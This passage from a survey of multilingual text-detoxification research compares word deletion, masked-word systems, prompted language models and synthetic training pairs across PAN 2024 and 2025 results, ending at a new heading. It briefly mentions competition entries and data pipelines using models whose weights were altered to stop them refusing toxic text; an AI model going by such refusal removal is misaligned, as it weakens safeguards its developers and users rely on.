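The system counts as unsupervised, with one small reservation. For the word frequencies in step 2, Gangopadhyay and colleagues used the toxic and neutral sides of the released pairs as separate collections, without the alignment. They say any toxic and neutral text would have worked. But the two sides of the pairs are about the same subjects, so the words that differ in frequency are mostly toxic. Unrelated collections would also differ in topic, which might lead the system to mask harmless words.

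| Language | Less toxic | Same meaning | Fluent | Joint score | Delete | SmurfCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 | **0.750** | 0.653 | 0.683 |
| German | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | **0.718** | 0.574 | 0.697 |
| Amharic | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.615 | 0.629 | **0.715** |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.613 | 0.649 | **0.819** |
| Ukrainian | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.484 | 0.598 | **0.840** |
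| Chinese | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.374 | 0.426 | **0.598** |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.551 | **0.726** |

In Hindi and German, masked-word prediction scored higher than SmurfCat, by 0.07 and 0.02, although it was trained on no pairs and SmurfCat was trained on 74,900. Both leads could be due to chance, but even a tie would be notable given that difference in training. In German, masked-word prediction also matched the human rewrites, which scored 0.715.

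The word lists for Hindi and German are short, and Delete left a lot of toxicity in place in both languages. The masking system's looser matching and word frequencies seem to have made up for this. In Hindi, raters gave it 0.93 for removing toxicity and gave Delete 0.67. In German, the scores were 0.79 and 0.59.

The method failed in Spanish, where it kept the meaning in only 28% of sentences, even though its automatic similarity score was fairly high, at 0.82. This team produced the Chinese near-copies mentioned above. The paper doesn't explain them, but Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would compare a whole sentence with each entry on the list and find no match. The team also dropped words of fewer than three characters from its frequency-based list, which would exclude most Chinese words.

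Over the seven languages, the masking system averaged 0.536, about the same as the mT5 baseline's 0.542 and below Delete's 0.583. SmurfCat averaged 0.725. On automatic J, the masking system had scored higher than both baselines, with 0.324 against 0.288 for Delete and 0.284 for mT5.

It also scored much higher on J than the multilingual version of CondBERT, which averaged 0.202 on the same seven test sets. That version did very badly in Amharic, probably because its BERT model had been trained on little or no Amharic text. XLM-R's training text included all nine languages.

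Having pairs didn't guarantee a good result for this team either. In English, where it trained BART on the large set of pairs, it scored 0.741. In Russian, it trained T5 on 11,090 pairs and scored 0.003, the worst result in any language. Raters found 2% of the Russian outputs as fluent as the originals. The training loss had looked normal, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues learned that the text was meaningless only from the human evaluation. They attribute this to T5, which produced strings that weren't Russian words, and recommend having native speakers check the output.

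### Instructions and example pairs

SomethingAwful got the highest score in the human evaluation, 0.774. The entry relied mostly on prompting Llama 3 70B, with the model's weights changed to stop it from refusing to handle toxic text. The prompt contained ten example rewrites, so the entry doesn't count as unsupervised. It scored higher than the human rewrites in Spanish, German and Russian.

Another participant gave Llama 3 70B an instruction but no examples and scored 0.564, almost the same as Delete. The model's rewrites were about as good as SomethingAwful's at reducing toxicity, averaging 0.90 against 0.92, but they kept the meaning in only 70% of cases, compared with 87% for SomethingAwful. The mT5 baseline and SmurfCat differ in the same way, so in both comparisons nearly all of the improvement came from preserving the meaning.

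The examples may not explain all of the difference, since the two entries also differed in their prompts and in the change to the model's weights. Other teams put examples in Llama 3's prompt and scored from 0.516 to 0.708. A team that prompted GPT-3.5 in several steps, apparently without examples, scored 0.576. On average, the unsupervised prompted systems did no better than a word list, but in English they scored far higher, with 0.737 for Llama 3 and 0.858 for GPT-3.5.

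The MarSanAI team may have come closest to matching systems trained on parallel pairs without using any pairs itself. It trained the language model Mistral 7B with a toxicity classifier as the reward and scored 0.889 in English, slightly above the human rewrites, and 0.704 in Russian. Dementieva and colleagues mention only the reward when they describe the system, but the team entered only the two languages that had thousands of pairs, so it may well have trained on those pairs first.

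The model's proficiency in the language also matters a great deal. Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got the highest scores in Chinese (0.838) and English (0.907) but scored 0.340 in Hindi. Its prompt contained English and Russian examples that Kimi itself had rewritten. In Amharic, one team's prompted Llama 3 scored 0.065. SomethingAwful trained an mT0-XL on the Amharic pairs instead of using Llama for that language, and scored 0.715, level with SmurfCat.

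## Fifteen languages: the PAN 2025 shared task

In 2025 the PAN organisers used SmurfCat's mT0 as a baseline and added six languages for which they released no training pairs. On the automatic joint score, mT0 scored higher than Delete by an average of 0.139 in the nine languages with pairs and 0.062 in the six without. Its lead was about 0.25 in English and 0.24 in French, but close to zero in Tatar and negative in Hebrew and Hinglish.

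### Nine languages with pairs and six without

Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, kept the 2024 training pairs and test sentences for the nine earlier languages. They collected 600 new pairs each in Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English, usually in Latin letters). Teams saw only the toxic sentence from each new pair.

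Teams still had data for the new languages. Voronin, Moskovsky and Sushko (2025) report in *nikita.sushko at TextDetox CLEF 2025* that the organisers supplied a toxic word list for every language and unpaired sentences labelled as toxic or neutral. Most languages had about 5,000 labelled sentences, while Hinglish had 4,360 and Hebrew had 2,010.

The joint score also uses new measures of similarity and fluency, and STA now depends on the input and the human rewrite. An output gets 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than the input, and 1 if the classifier rates it less toxic than the human rewrite.

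The new STA gives high scores to unchanged text, between 0.52 and 0.74 depending on the language, for reasons not given in the published rules. Copying the English input therefore scored a J of 0.353, against 0.02 in the 2022 *ParaDetox* comparison. This high baseline makes the gaps between systems look smaller.

### The baselines in each language

The table gives the automatic J. GPT-4 got an instruction and no example pairs, so it counts as unsupervised.

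| Language | Duplicate | Delete | mT0 | GPT-4 | mT0 minus Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.727 | 0.708 | +0.254 |
| Russian | 0.424 | 0.514 | 0.754 | 0.706 | +0.240 |
| Ukrainian | 0.442 | 0.581 | 0.770 | 0.747 | +0.189 |
| German | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.757 | 0.728 | +0.171 |
| Hindi | 0.417 | 0.480 | 0.627 | 0.605 | +0.147 |
| Arabic | 0.564 | 0.611 | 0.715 | 0.603 | +0.104 |
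| Spanish | 0.566 | 0.603 | 0.696 | 0.708 | +0.093 |
| Amharic | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.491 | 0.412 | +0.030 |
| Chinese | 0.477 | 0.516 | 0.543 | 0.513 | +0.027 |
| **Average, with pairs** | **0.475** | **0.536** | **0.675** | **0.637** | **+0.139** |
| French | 0.447 | 0.518 | 0.760 | 0.780 | +0.242 |
| Japanese | 0.440 | 0.441 | 0.582 | 0.637 | +0.141 |
| Italian | 0.653 | 0.668 | 0.746 | 0.742 | +0.078 |
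| Tatar | 0.510 | 0.573 | 0.580 | 0.468 | +0.007 |
| Hebrew | 0.425 | 0.436 | 0.415 | 0.513 | −0.021 |
| Hinglish | 0.419 | 0.425 | 0.351 | 0.333 | −0.074 |
| **Average, without pairs** | **0.482** | **0.510** | **0.572** | **0.579** | **+0.062** |

The human rewrites averaged 0.854 in the first group and 0.847 in the second. In the languages with training pairs, mT0 closed 53% of the gap between the score for copying the input and the human score, GPT-4 closed 43% and Delete 16%. In the languages without pairs, mT0 closed 25%, GPT-4 27% and Delete 8%.

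Missing pairs do not explain all of mT0's decline. Its average fell by 0.103 from the first group to the second, but GPT-4's average also fell, by 0.058, and GPT-4 used no pairs in either group. So perhaps half of mT0's decline comes from harder languages or different test sentences. mT0 also had an unusual advantage in the first group, because SmurfCat had already tuned it on the toxic sentences of the 2024 test set, which the 2025 organisers reused.

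Dementieva and colleagues' scores for GPT-4 and mT0 in the new languages differ by only 0.007 on average, and mT0 scored 0.112 higher in Tatar and slightly higher in Hinglish. This contradicts their statement that GPT-4 clearly outperformed mT0 in every new language except Italian. mT0's lead in the other nine languages is only weak evidence about prompting in general, because this version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023. The choice of prompted model also mattered. With the same prompt, o3-mini averaged 0.562 in those nine languages and 0.484 in the new ones, where it did no better than copying the input.

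Back-translation did worse than deleting words in both groups, with averages of 0.481 and 0.342.

### A language model as judge

Dementieva and colleagues used models, not human raters, to score the 2025 outputs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on human ratings from the 2022 and 2024 competitions, none of which were in the six new languages. They then used it on 100 sentences per language to determine which of two texts was more toxic and whether they meant the same. xCOMET still supplied the fluency score.

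| Language | Delete | mT0 | GPT-4 | mT0 minus Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.453 | 0.843 | 0.858 | +0.390 |
| Russian | 0.583 | 0.809 | 0.778 | +0.226 |
| Ukrainian | 0.577 | 0.770 | 0.723 | +0.193 |
| German | 0.564 | 0.825 | 0.807 | +0.261 |
| Hindi | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.647 | +0.185 |
| Arabic | 0.610 | 0.791 | 0.686 | +0.181 |
| Spanish | 0.543 | 0.764 | 0.800 | +0.221 |
| Amharic | 0.499 | 0.639 | 0.482 | +0.140 |
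| Chinese | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.654 | +0.087 |
| **Average, with pairs** | **0.558** | **0.768** | **0.715** | **+0.210** |
| French | 0.576 | 0.793 | 0.865 | +0.217 |
| Japanese | 0.443 | 0.711 | 0.779 | +0.268 |
| Italian | 0.628 | 0.749 | 0.790 | +0.121 |
| Tatar | 0.521 | 0.598 | 0.438 | +0.077 |
| Hebrew | 0.496 | 0.501 | 0.578 | +0.005 |
| Hinglish | 0.486 | 0.494 | 0.524 | +0.008 |
| **Average, without pairs** | **0.525** | **0.641** | **0.662** | **+0.116** |

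On the judge's scores, mT0 had a larger lead over Delete in 13 of the 15 languages and no longer scored below it in any. But its lead was still nearly half smaller in the languages without parallel training pairs than in those with them.

GPT-4 is a stronger unsupervised system than Delete, however, and mT0's average lead over it in the first group is only 0.038 on J and 0.053 on the judge's scores. In the second group, GPT-4 is slightly ahead on both measures. The judge also scored GPT-4 higher than mT0 in English and Spanish, where mT0 had plenty of training pairs.

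In Amharic, Delete and Duplicate both got a J of 0.461, so mT0's lead over Delete is the same as its lead over leaving the text unchanged. The judge's toxicity score for Delete, however, implies that deletion improved roughly a third of the sentences. The automatic classifier may have failed to detect this because it gave even the unchanged Amharic text an STA of 0.73. Either way, Delete does too little to show what an unsupervised method could achieve in Amharic.

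### Why the lead varies

mT0's leads in English and Russian are almost the same size but have different causes. In English, Delete removed much of the toxicity (an STA of 0.826, against 0.920 for mT0) but left broken sentences, with a fluency of 0.663 against 0.893. In Russian its fluency was nearly as good as mT0's, at 0.869 against 0.895, but its STA was only 0.663, compared with 0.944. French resembles Russian in this respect.

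The word lists vary hugely in length:

| Entries | Languages |
|---|---|
| Under 300 | Hindi (133), Hinglish (209), Amharic (245), German (247) |
| 300 to 1,000 | Japanese (328), Arabic (430), Hebrew (731), Italian (815) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Spanish (1,200), French (1,290), English (3,390), Chinese (3,840), Ukrainian (7,360) |
| Over 10,000 | Tatar (15,600), Russian (141,000) |

Longer lists helped Delete. It improved on copying by an average of 0.080 in the seven languages whose lists have more than 1,000 entries and by 0.020 in the other eight. Hindi is an exception, with a gain of 0.063 from the shortest list.

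But short lists can't explain why mT0's lead over Delete was largest in English, French and Russian. All three have fairly long lists, and Delete worked better there than in most languages, though mT0 did much better still. In Amharic and Hinglish, the lists are short and mT0 did badly too.

Related languages in the training data probably account for some of mT0's success in the new languages. Dementieva and colleagues credit Spanish pairs for its good Italian results, and these pairs may have helped with French too. Russian pairs could well have helped with Tatar, even though the languages are unrelated, because Tatar speakers borrow many Russian obscenities and switch between the two languages.

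mT0 had trained on Arabic and Amharic, which are in the same family as Hebrew, but that wasn't enough for it to do well in Hebrew. It removed more toxicity than Delete, but its output was less fluent (0.705 against 0.772) and further from the original meaning. In Hinglish, mT0 removed no more toxicity than Delete and scored 0.068 below an unchanged copy, even though it had trained on both Hindi and English. The Hindi in Hinglish is written in Latin letters with no fixed spelling, so it must have looked quite unlike the Hindi training pairs.

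*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* compared several ways of grouping the 15 languages to see which best explained its system's scores. The amount of digital text available in a language accounted for two thirds of the variation, and language family for 59%. These explanations overlap, since six of the eight languages in the paper's high-resource group are Indo-European.

The kind of toxicity also matters, because a word list works best when the offence lies in single words. The test sets differ in this because researchers collected them in different ways. The Japanese sentences came from a search for keywords on the list that Delete later used. The Hebrew sentences came from a news forum, and according to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* they mix explicit insults with political disapproval and partisan hate. Removing a word does little about the disapproval and hate. The annotators for the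 new languages also had instructions to delete only as a last resort, so scores that compare outputs with their rewrites will favour systems that rephrase.

The Hebrew results deserve extra caution. A language model drafted the reference rewrites and people corrected them, but the judge gave these rewrites only 0.58 for preserving meaning. Their joint score, 0.528, was lower than GPT-4's.

### Choosing a method for each language

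In *Team The Toxinators 2000 at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, Totok, Ermolaev and colleagues (2025) argue that no method suits every language. They tested a variant of Delete that also cuts toxic strings out of longer words. If the word list contains an insult but not its plural, this variant removes the insult and leaves the plural ending. For their competition entry, they chose between mT0, the word list and a combination of the two.

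| Language | Delete | Cutting strings out of words | mT0 | Team's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.473 | 0.430 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Russian | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Ukrainian | 0.581 | 0.694 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Arabic | 0.611 | 0.565 | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| Japanese | 0.441 | 0.636 | 0.582 | 0.644 |
| Tatar | 0.573 | 0.572 | 0.580 | 0.617 |
| Hinglish | 0.425 | 0.449 | 0.351 | 0.449 |

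In Japanese, the variant used the same 328 entries but scored 0.195 higher than Delete, beat mT0 and practically matched GPT-4. The official Delete program had evidently failed to find the words, probably because Japanese doesn't put spaces between them. mT0's apparent lead of 0.141 over Delete in Japanese was therefore due to that failure.

In Ukrainian, cutting strings reduced mT0's lead from 0.189 to 0.076. It made much less difference in Russian, presumably because the list of 141,000 entries already contains most inflected forms. Both of the large gains may overstate how well the method works, because the Ukrainian sentences also came from a search for obscene words. The variant averaged 0.545 over the six new languages, only 0.027 below mT0.

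Using the word list before mT0 gave the team the best Tatar score in the competition. In Japanese, it raised mT0's score by 0.062, but the word list alone achieved nearly all of that gain. In English, removing toxic words first lowered mT0's score from 0.727 to 0.676. This may be because mT0 can already detect the toxic words and uses them to infer the writer's meaning.

Totok and colleagues conclude that dictionary methods work best for low-resource languages such as Tatar. But their Tatar figures support a combination of methods, with the word list alone scoring slightly below mT0. They submitted a word list's output alone only in Hinglish, where several other teams did better.

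In English, they also tested Flan-T5-small, a seq2seq model trained on *ParaDetox* and other pairs, which scored 0.686, and a prompted Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which scored 0.628. Training small add-ons for Llama on 50 or 200 examples made almost no difference (0.627 and 0.626).

### Making pairs for the new languages

For the new languages, "without parallel data" meant only that the organisers supplied no pairs, and teams could make their own. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes the system of the ducanhhbtt team, which had the highest automatic average in both groups, at 0.685 and 0.643. The team machine-translated all 3,600 released pairs into each of the six new languages, which gave 21,600 translated pairs.

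The system is built on Gemma 3, a multilingual model from Google with 12 billion weights. The team trained an added 0.55% of that number in three rounds:

1. Train on pairs in all 15 languages.
2. Train again on the new languages only, at a lower learning rate.
3. Have the model rewrite toxic sentences from the unpaired data, filter the results and train on those.

The prompt has the model find the toxic parts, work out the meaning, rewrite the sentence and check the result. It also marks words from the toxic list and includes three example pairs whose toxic sentences resemble the input.

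On the development data, prompting Gemma in this way gave a J of 0.650 in the languages with pairs and 0.592 in the others. After the later rounds of training, the scores were 0.692 and 0.642, which are modest and about equal gains of 0.042 and 0.050. The prompt for the new languages included machine-made example pairs, so even the lower scores don't measure what Gemma could do without pairs.

In the final test, GemDetox beat mT0 by only 0.010 in the first group but by 0.071 in the second. Its advantage was largest in Hinglish (0.160) and Hebrew (0.116). Gemma is a larger and newer model than mT0, so the advantage can't be attributed entirely to the translated pairs. In Tatar, GemDetox scored 0.556, below both mT0 and Delete, and the judge also placed it below Delete.

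The scores are in some doubt because, according to the paper, the system wrote three candidates per sentence and kept the one with the highest J against the human rewrite. Any score obtained this way is too high, but the team presumably did this only where it had the human rewrites, which the organisers hadn't released for the new languages. The judge ranked the system second in both groups. The team read samples of its own output and found that about 30% of the Amharic rewrites were ungrammatical or meaningless.

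Other attempts to make pairs went badly. In *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained SmurfCat's mT0 further on the 3,600 released pairs and 600 artificial ones, which they made by inserting toxic words from the new languages into template sentences. The entry averaged 0.612 in the first group of languages and 0.471 in the second. It scored worse than the untouched mT0 in both groups and worse than copying the input in the second.

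Voronin and colleagues used large language models to write tens of thousands of synthetic pairs, though hardly any in Hebrew or Tatar. An mT0-large trained on these and the human pairs averaged 0.571 in the first group but 0.337 in the second, far below Delete's 0.510. When they trained SmurfCat's model on the same mixture, its average fell from 0.675 to 0.628 in the first group and from 0.572 to 0.512 in the second. They suspect that the unfiltered data undid some of the model's earlier preference tuning.

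### Unsupervised methods missing from the comparison

The organisers did not run a denoising model, a masked-word system like CondBERT or a steered paraphraser like ParaGeDi, and none of the entries they describe was a system of this kind. The labelled sentences would have been enough to build at least a system like CondBERT.

Such a system might have narrowed the gap in some languages. In the 2024 human ratings, the masked-word system by Gangopadhyay and colleagues beat Delete in Hindi and German but did much worse in Spanish, so results would probably have varied by language in 2025 too.

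Totok and colleagues tried paraphrasers without steering. One English model, trained on general paraphrases, scored at most 0.208, below the 0.353 for copying the input. It reached 0.606 after training on *ParaDetox* pairs. A Ukrainian text-editing model told to paraphrase scored 0.338, compared with 0.442 for copying.

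## Substitutes for human-written pairs

Several PAN 2025 teams made their own pairs for the new languages, and some ended up with a worse model than they started with. Machine-written pairs have worked better where researchers generated many candidate rewrites and discarded most of them. In German, Spanish and Russian, a model trained on 4,000 synthetic pairs per language got a higher J than the same model trained on 400 human pairs. Models can also be trained on toxic text with a reward, and in English this has matched full training on pairs while using few or no human rewrites. Almost all of this evidence comes from automatic evaluation, and the models used to grade the output were often closely related to those used to select the training data.

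### Machine-written rewrites

*DetoxLLM* (2024), an early attempt to replace human-written pairs, used ChatGPT to write the neutral sentences, explain why each original was toxic and check whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same. The developers then trained Llama 2 and other models on this data. When Yu and colleagues ran the released model on the *ParaDetox* test set, 95% of its outputs passed as non-toxic and 98% as fluent, but similarity was only 0.59. Its J was 0.55, compared with 0.66 for BART trained on human-written pairs in the same evaluation.

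The pairs probably caused this. Rewrites in the *DetoxLLM* data have an average similarity of 0.45 to their originals, compared with 0.77 for the human rewrites in *ParaDetox*. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower similarity to ChatGPT rewriting whole sentences, though the web addresses and usernames in those texts may also lower the score.

*LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation* (2024) reports a better result for English. It used open models, modified so that they would not refuse, to write new pairs based on *ParaDetox*. A rewriter trained on these pairs did about as well on automatic scores as one trained on the human pairs, and better in manual evaluation. The models' rewrites could therefore replace the human ones, at least for sentences that people had already shown could be rewritten.

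*SynthDetoxM* extends the idea to German, French, Spanish and Russian, with much stricter selection:

1. Collect sentences that people have labelled toxic. Split long comments and drop the parts in which Perspective, the public toxicity classifier, finds nothing toxic.
2. Put ten human-written example pairs in a prompt.
3. Have nine open models, with 8 to 70 billion weights, rewrite the sentences.
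4. Discard refusals, and rewrites that remove less than half of the measured toxicity.
5. For each sentence, keep the rewrite with the highest product of STA and SIM.

The product in step 5 catches two common failures. A model that copies the input gets a low STA, and a refusal that step 4 misses gets a low SIM because its meaning differs from the input's.

The researchers also chose the example pairs by formula. If n(x) and n(y) are the probabilities that the original and the rewrite are non-toxic, a pair scores

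1 − [n(x) / n(y)] · (1 − SIM(x, y))

For example, a pair whose rewrite has a similarity of 0.8 and raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1 − 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.98. If the rewrite raised the probability only to 0.2, the pair would score 0.90. The method still needs human pairs, but very few. French had none to choose from, so annotators wrote ten.

The final set has 4,000 pairs in each language, and no single model wrote most of the data. Qwen 2.5 had the most accepted rewrites overall, but only because of its strong results in Russian. Llama 3.1 70B led in German and French, and Mistral Small narrowly led in Spanish. Qwen also occasionally inserted Chinese text, which is one reason to filter strictly.

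### Four hundred human pairs against four thousand synthetic ones

To test their synthetic pairs, the researchers trained mT0-XL on German, Spanish and Russian together, using either those pairs or the 400 human-written pairs per language from PAN 2024. They also split the synthetic set into ten parts of 400 pairs per language, trained a model on each and averaged the results. The test sentences and the J formula come from PAN 2024. The researchers gave the prompted models ten example pairs.

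| System | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0, 4,000 synthetic pairs per language | **0.482** | **0.470** | **0.546** |
| mT0, 400 synthetic pairs per language | 0.460 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
| mT0, 400 human pairs per language | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.472 |
| Qwen 2.5, prompted | 0.402 | 0.443 | 0.428 |
| Gemma 2, prompted | 0.353 | 0.380 | 0.404 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.394 | 0.341 | 0.357 |
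| Mistral Nemo, prompted | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.258 |
| Delete | 0.362 | 0.319 | 0.255 |
| Duplicate | 0.287 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Human rewrites | 0.733 | 0.709 | 0.732 |

The full synthetic set beat the human pairs in all three languages. With equal amounts of data, though, the difference was 0.014 in German and 0.003 in Russian, and only Spanish showed a clear gain, of 0.058. Most of the benefit in German and Russian came from having ten times as many pairs. (Every run made two passes through its data, so the larger set also meant ten times as much training.)

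mT0 trained on the full set also beat every prompted model in the comparison, including models that had written its training data. This is less odd than it sounds, because mT0 learned from the best of nine attempts at each sentence. Its lead over Delete was 0.120 in German, 0.151 in Spanish and 0.291 in Russian. With human pairs, the leads were 0.084, 0.025 and 0.217. So if synthetic pairs count as paired training, they make the measured gap to a word list wider.

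A second results table in the same paper gives different scores for the same models. The project page for the conference version of *SynthDetoxM* repeats the scores shown above. In the second table, the models trained on human pairs score 0.383 in German, 0.335 in Spanish and 0.434 in Russian, and those trained on the full synthetic set score 0.484, 0.471 and 0.521. The models trained on synthetic pairs score higher in both versions, but their lead in German is 0.036 in the first and 0.101 in the second.

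The German results are shaky for another reason. Across the ten synthetic subsets, J had a standard deviation of 0.117 in German, against 0.023 in Spanish and 0.014 in Russian. In German, the choice of 400 pairs apparently matters far more than who wrote them, and there was only one human-written set to test.

The comparison also favours the synthetic pairs because the researchers had selected them for high similarity and low toxicity, using models much like those used to compute J. Nobody filtered the human pairs this way. In Yu and colleagues' English experiment, filtering human pairs for similarity also helped a little.

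The researchers write that training on the synthetic pairs first and the human pairs afterwards lowered J in every language. But in their more detailed table, J fell in Spanish, from 0.471 to 0.413, hardly changed in German, and rose in Russian, from 0.521 to 0.540. In all three languages, the extra training made the model's output closer to the input and left more toxicity in place.

GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the fully synthetic model's output in 59% of comparisons and the human-pair model's in 19%. The researchers suggest that human rewrites may be too nuanced for a fairly small model to learn from. That is possible, but without human ratings we can't tell whether the synthetic model's rewrites are really better.

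### Writing the toxic side instead

In all of these datasets the toxic sentences came from people. The opposite approach is to take neutral sentences, which are plentiful, and have a model make them toxic. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested this with five language models. They trained BART on each model's pairs and scored it on the *ParaDetox* test set, using a different similarity model from the original comparison.

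Training on human-written pairs gave a J of 0.481. Pairs made by having a model write toxic versions of the neutral *ParaDetox* sentences gave 0.428 to 0.459, and pairs built from negative film reviews gave only 0.322 to 0.362.

Pletenev and colleagues attribute the losses to vocabulary. The human-written training data contained 390 different insults, while the models used between 293 and 386 and relied heavily on one swearword. A rewriter that learns from the models' text is therefore trained on few examples of the other insults.

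This can't be the whole explanation. One of the sets made from film reviews contained 386 different insults, almost as many as the human data, yet J was 0.338. Similarity was 0.49 for that set, against 0.63 with human pairs. As Pletenev and colleagues also note, making an already negative review toxic often changed its meaning. Film reviews are also not much like the online comments in the test set.

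Malmi and colleagues' silver data, which paired machine-written inputs with human-written targets, worked well for joining sentences. For detoxification, it seems better to pair human-written toxic inputs with machine-written polite targets.

### Sixty-eight thousand pairs in Bengali

A large synthetic set does not guarantee a good rewriter. Mohsin, Ahsan and colleagues (2025), in *BANGLANIRTOX*, built one with 68,041 toxic Bengali sentences. They first compared Grok-3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a small sample, using six automatic measures. Gemini produced the most Pareto-optimal rewrites (those that no other rewrite beat on every measure), so they used it to generate the whole set, along with a short reason for each toxicity label.

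They then trained several models on the data and compared them with the usual baselines. The last column below multiplies the three average scores.

| System | STA | SIM | FL | Published J | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBART, *ParaDetox* pairs translated by Google | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.52 | **0.35** | 0.35 |
| Duplicate | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Delete | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
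| BanglaLlama, synthetic pairs | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| mBART, synthetic pairs | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| CondBERT with a Bengali BERT | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the models trained on their synthetic pairs strike the best balance. By the published J scores, these models did worse than Duplicate, the baseline that leaves the text unchanged. But the J scores for Duplicate and the other baseline, Delete, look wrong, because they are far above the product of each baseline's other scores, while J matches that product in every other row of the table. If the products are right, the models beat both baselines by a few hundredths at most.

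Training on human-written English pairs translated by Google worked much better than training on Bengali pairs written by Gemini. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that translation may itself neutralise some of the toxicity. The choice of translator also mattered a lot. When mBART translated the pairs instead of Google, the resulting model had an STA of 0.99 but a SIM of 0.15, meaning that its output was inoffensive but did not preserve the meaning of the input.

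CondBERT's output was rated toxic slightly more often than the unchanged input, which suggests that something went wrong in adapting the model. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well masked replacement works in Bengali.

### Translated pairs and 180 candidates in Tatar

Tatar is where mT0 and a word list had practically tied at PAN 2025. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* describes a system built for this one language. GemDetox, too, had relied on translated pairs, but it did worse than Delete in Tatar. Tatoxa's developers put more work into the translation:

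1. They trained NLLB-200, an open translation model, further on aligned Russian and Tatar sentences.
2. They used it to translate several sets of Russian detoxification pairs, and kept a pair only if both translated sentences had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the Russian. This left 31,218 pairs for training and 7,162 for validation.
3. They divided the training pairs into three parts and trained three small add-ons for mT0-XL, each time holding out a different part for checking.
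4. For each toxic sentence, each add-on writes 60 candidates. The system ranks all 180 by non-toxicity and similarity to the input and returns the best.

They tested it on the 600 Tatar sentences from PAN 2025 and on 701 new ones. Tatar writers online often type Russian letters in place of the special Tatar ones, so the new set has two reference rewrites for each toxic sentence typed that way, one in each spelling.

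| System | J, PAN 2025 set | J, new set | STA, new set | SIM, new set | FL, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatoxa | **0.695** | **0.680** | 0.970 | 0.858 | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 | 0.916 | 0.860 | 0.825 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.897 | 0.855 | 0.838 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.539 | 0.642 | 0.933 | 0.812 | 0.836 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.604 | 0.589 | 0.780 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
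| mT0, then word deletion | 0.616 | 0.598 | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.802 |
| Delete | 0.579 | 0.585 | 0.800 | 0.895 | 0.815 |
| mT0, English prompt | 0.580 | 0.537 | 0.742 | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| Human rewrites | 0.825 | 0.854 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.896 |

Tatoxa came first on both sets. On the new one, it leads Claude by only 0.020, entirely because of its higher STA, since Claude scored slightly higher on similarity and fluency. The ranking step would be expected to raise STA, because Tatoxa chooses among its candidates with an XLM-R toxicity classifier and the similarity model LaBSE, and the evaluation uses the same two kinds of model. The other systems apparently got one attempt per sentence. Tatoxa was not tested without the ranking, nor Claude with 180 attempts, so the translated pairs may be only part of the reason Tatoxa came first.

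The prompted models had three example rewrites in their instructions, so they don't count as unsupervised. They perform much better than older prompted models. At PAN 2025, GPT-4 with no examples scored 0.468 in Tatar, well below Delete, and Gemini now scores 0.636 on the same sentences. The Tatoxa paper concludes that commercial models still can't handle the task effectively. That seems too harsh, given that three of the four beat Delete on the new set by 0.057 to 0.075. However, the models rank differently on the two sets. Claude was third of the four on one and first on the other, possibly because the second set accepts both spellings.

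### French pairs for a Tatar rewriter

The same researchers tested how well training on untranslated pairs in other languages works for Tatar. They started with SmurfCat's mT0, which had already been trained on pairs and tuned on preferences, trained it further on 400 pairs in one language at a time, and scored it on the new Tatar set.

| Further training | J |
|---|---|
| Tatar pairs | 0.560 |
| French pairs | 0.557 |
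| All the other languages together | 0.542 |
| Hinglish pairs | 0.536 |
| Russian pairs | 0.490 |
| English pairs | 0.479 |

According to the abstract, transfer from other languages does significantly worse than training on Tatar data. This was true for most languages, but the difference between Tatar and French was a negligible 0.003. The paper suggests that French did well because mT0's earlier training included many French instructions. Chance could also explain the result, since there appears to have been one run per language on a few hundred pairs.

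Further training on 400 native Tatar pairs raised the model's J on this set only from 0.537 to 0.560, still below Delete's 0.585. The paper says that only English, Spanish and Russian failed to improve on the baseline. If the baseline is 0.537, most of the other languages also failed to improve on it.

Adding more foreign-language pairs didn't solve the problem. Performance levelled off or declined after about 5,000 Russian pairs and 7,000 English pairs, although the training sets were increased to 12,206 and 19,744. Yet Tatoxa itself learned from Russian pairs that had been translated into Tatar. The Russian rewrites were evidently useful once translated, although the ranking step makes it hard to say how useful.

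### Rules for isiXhosa and Yorùbá

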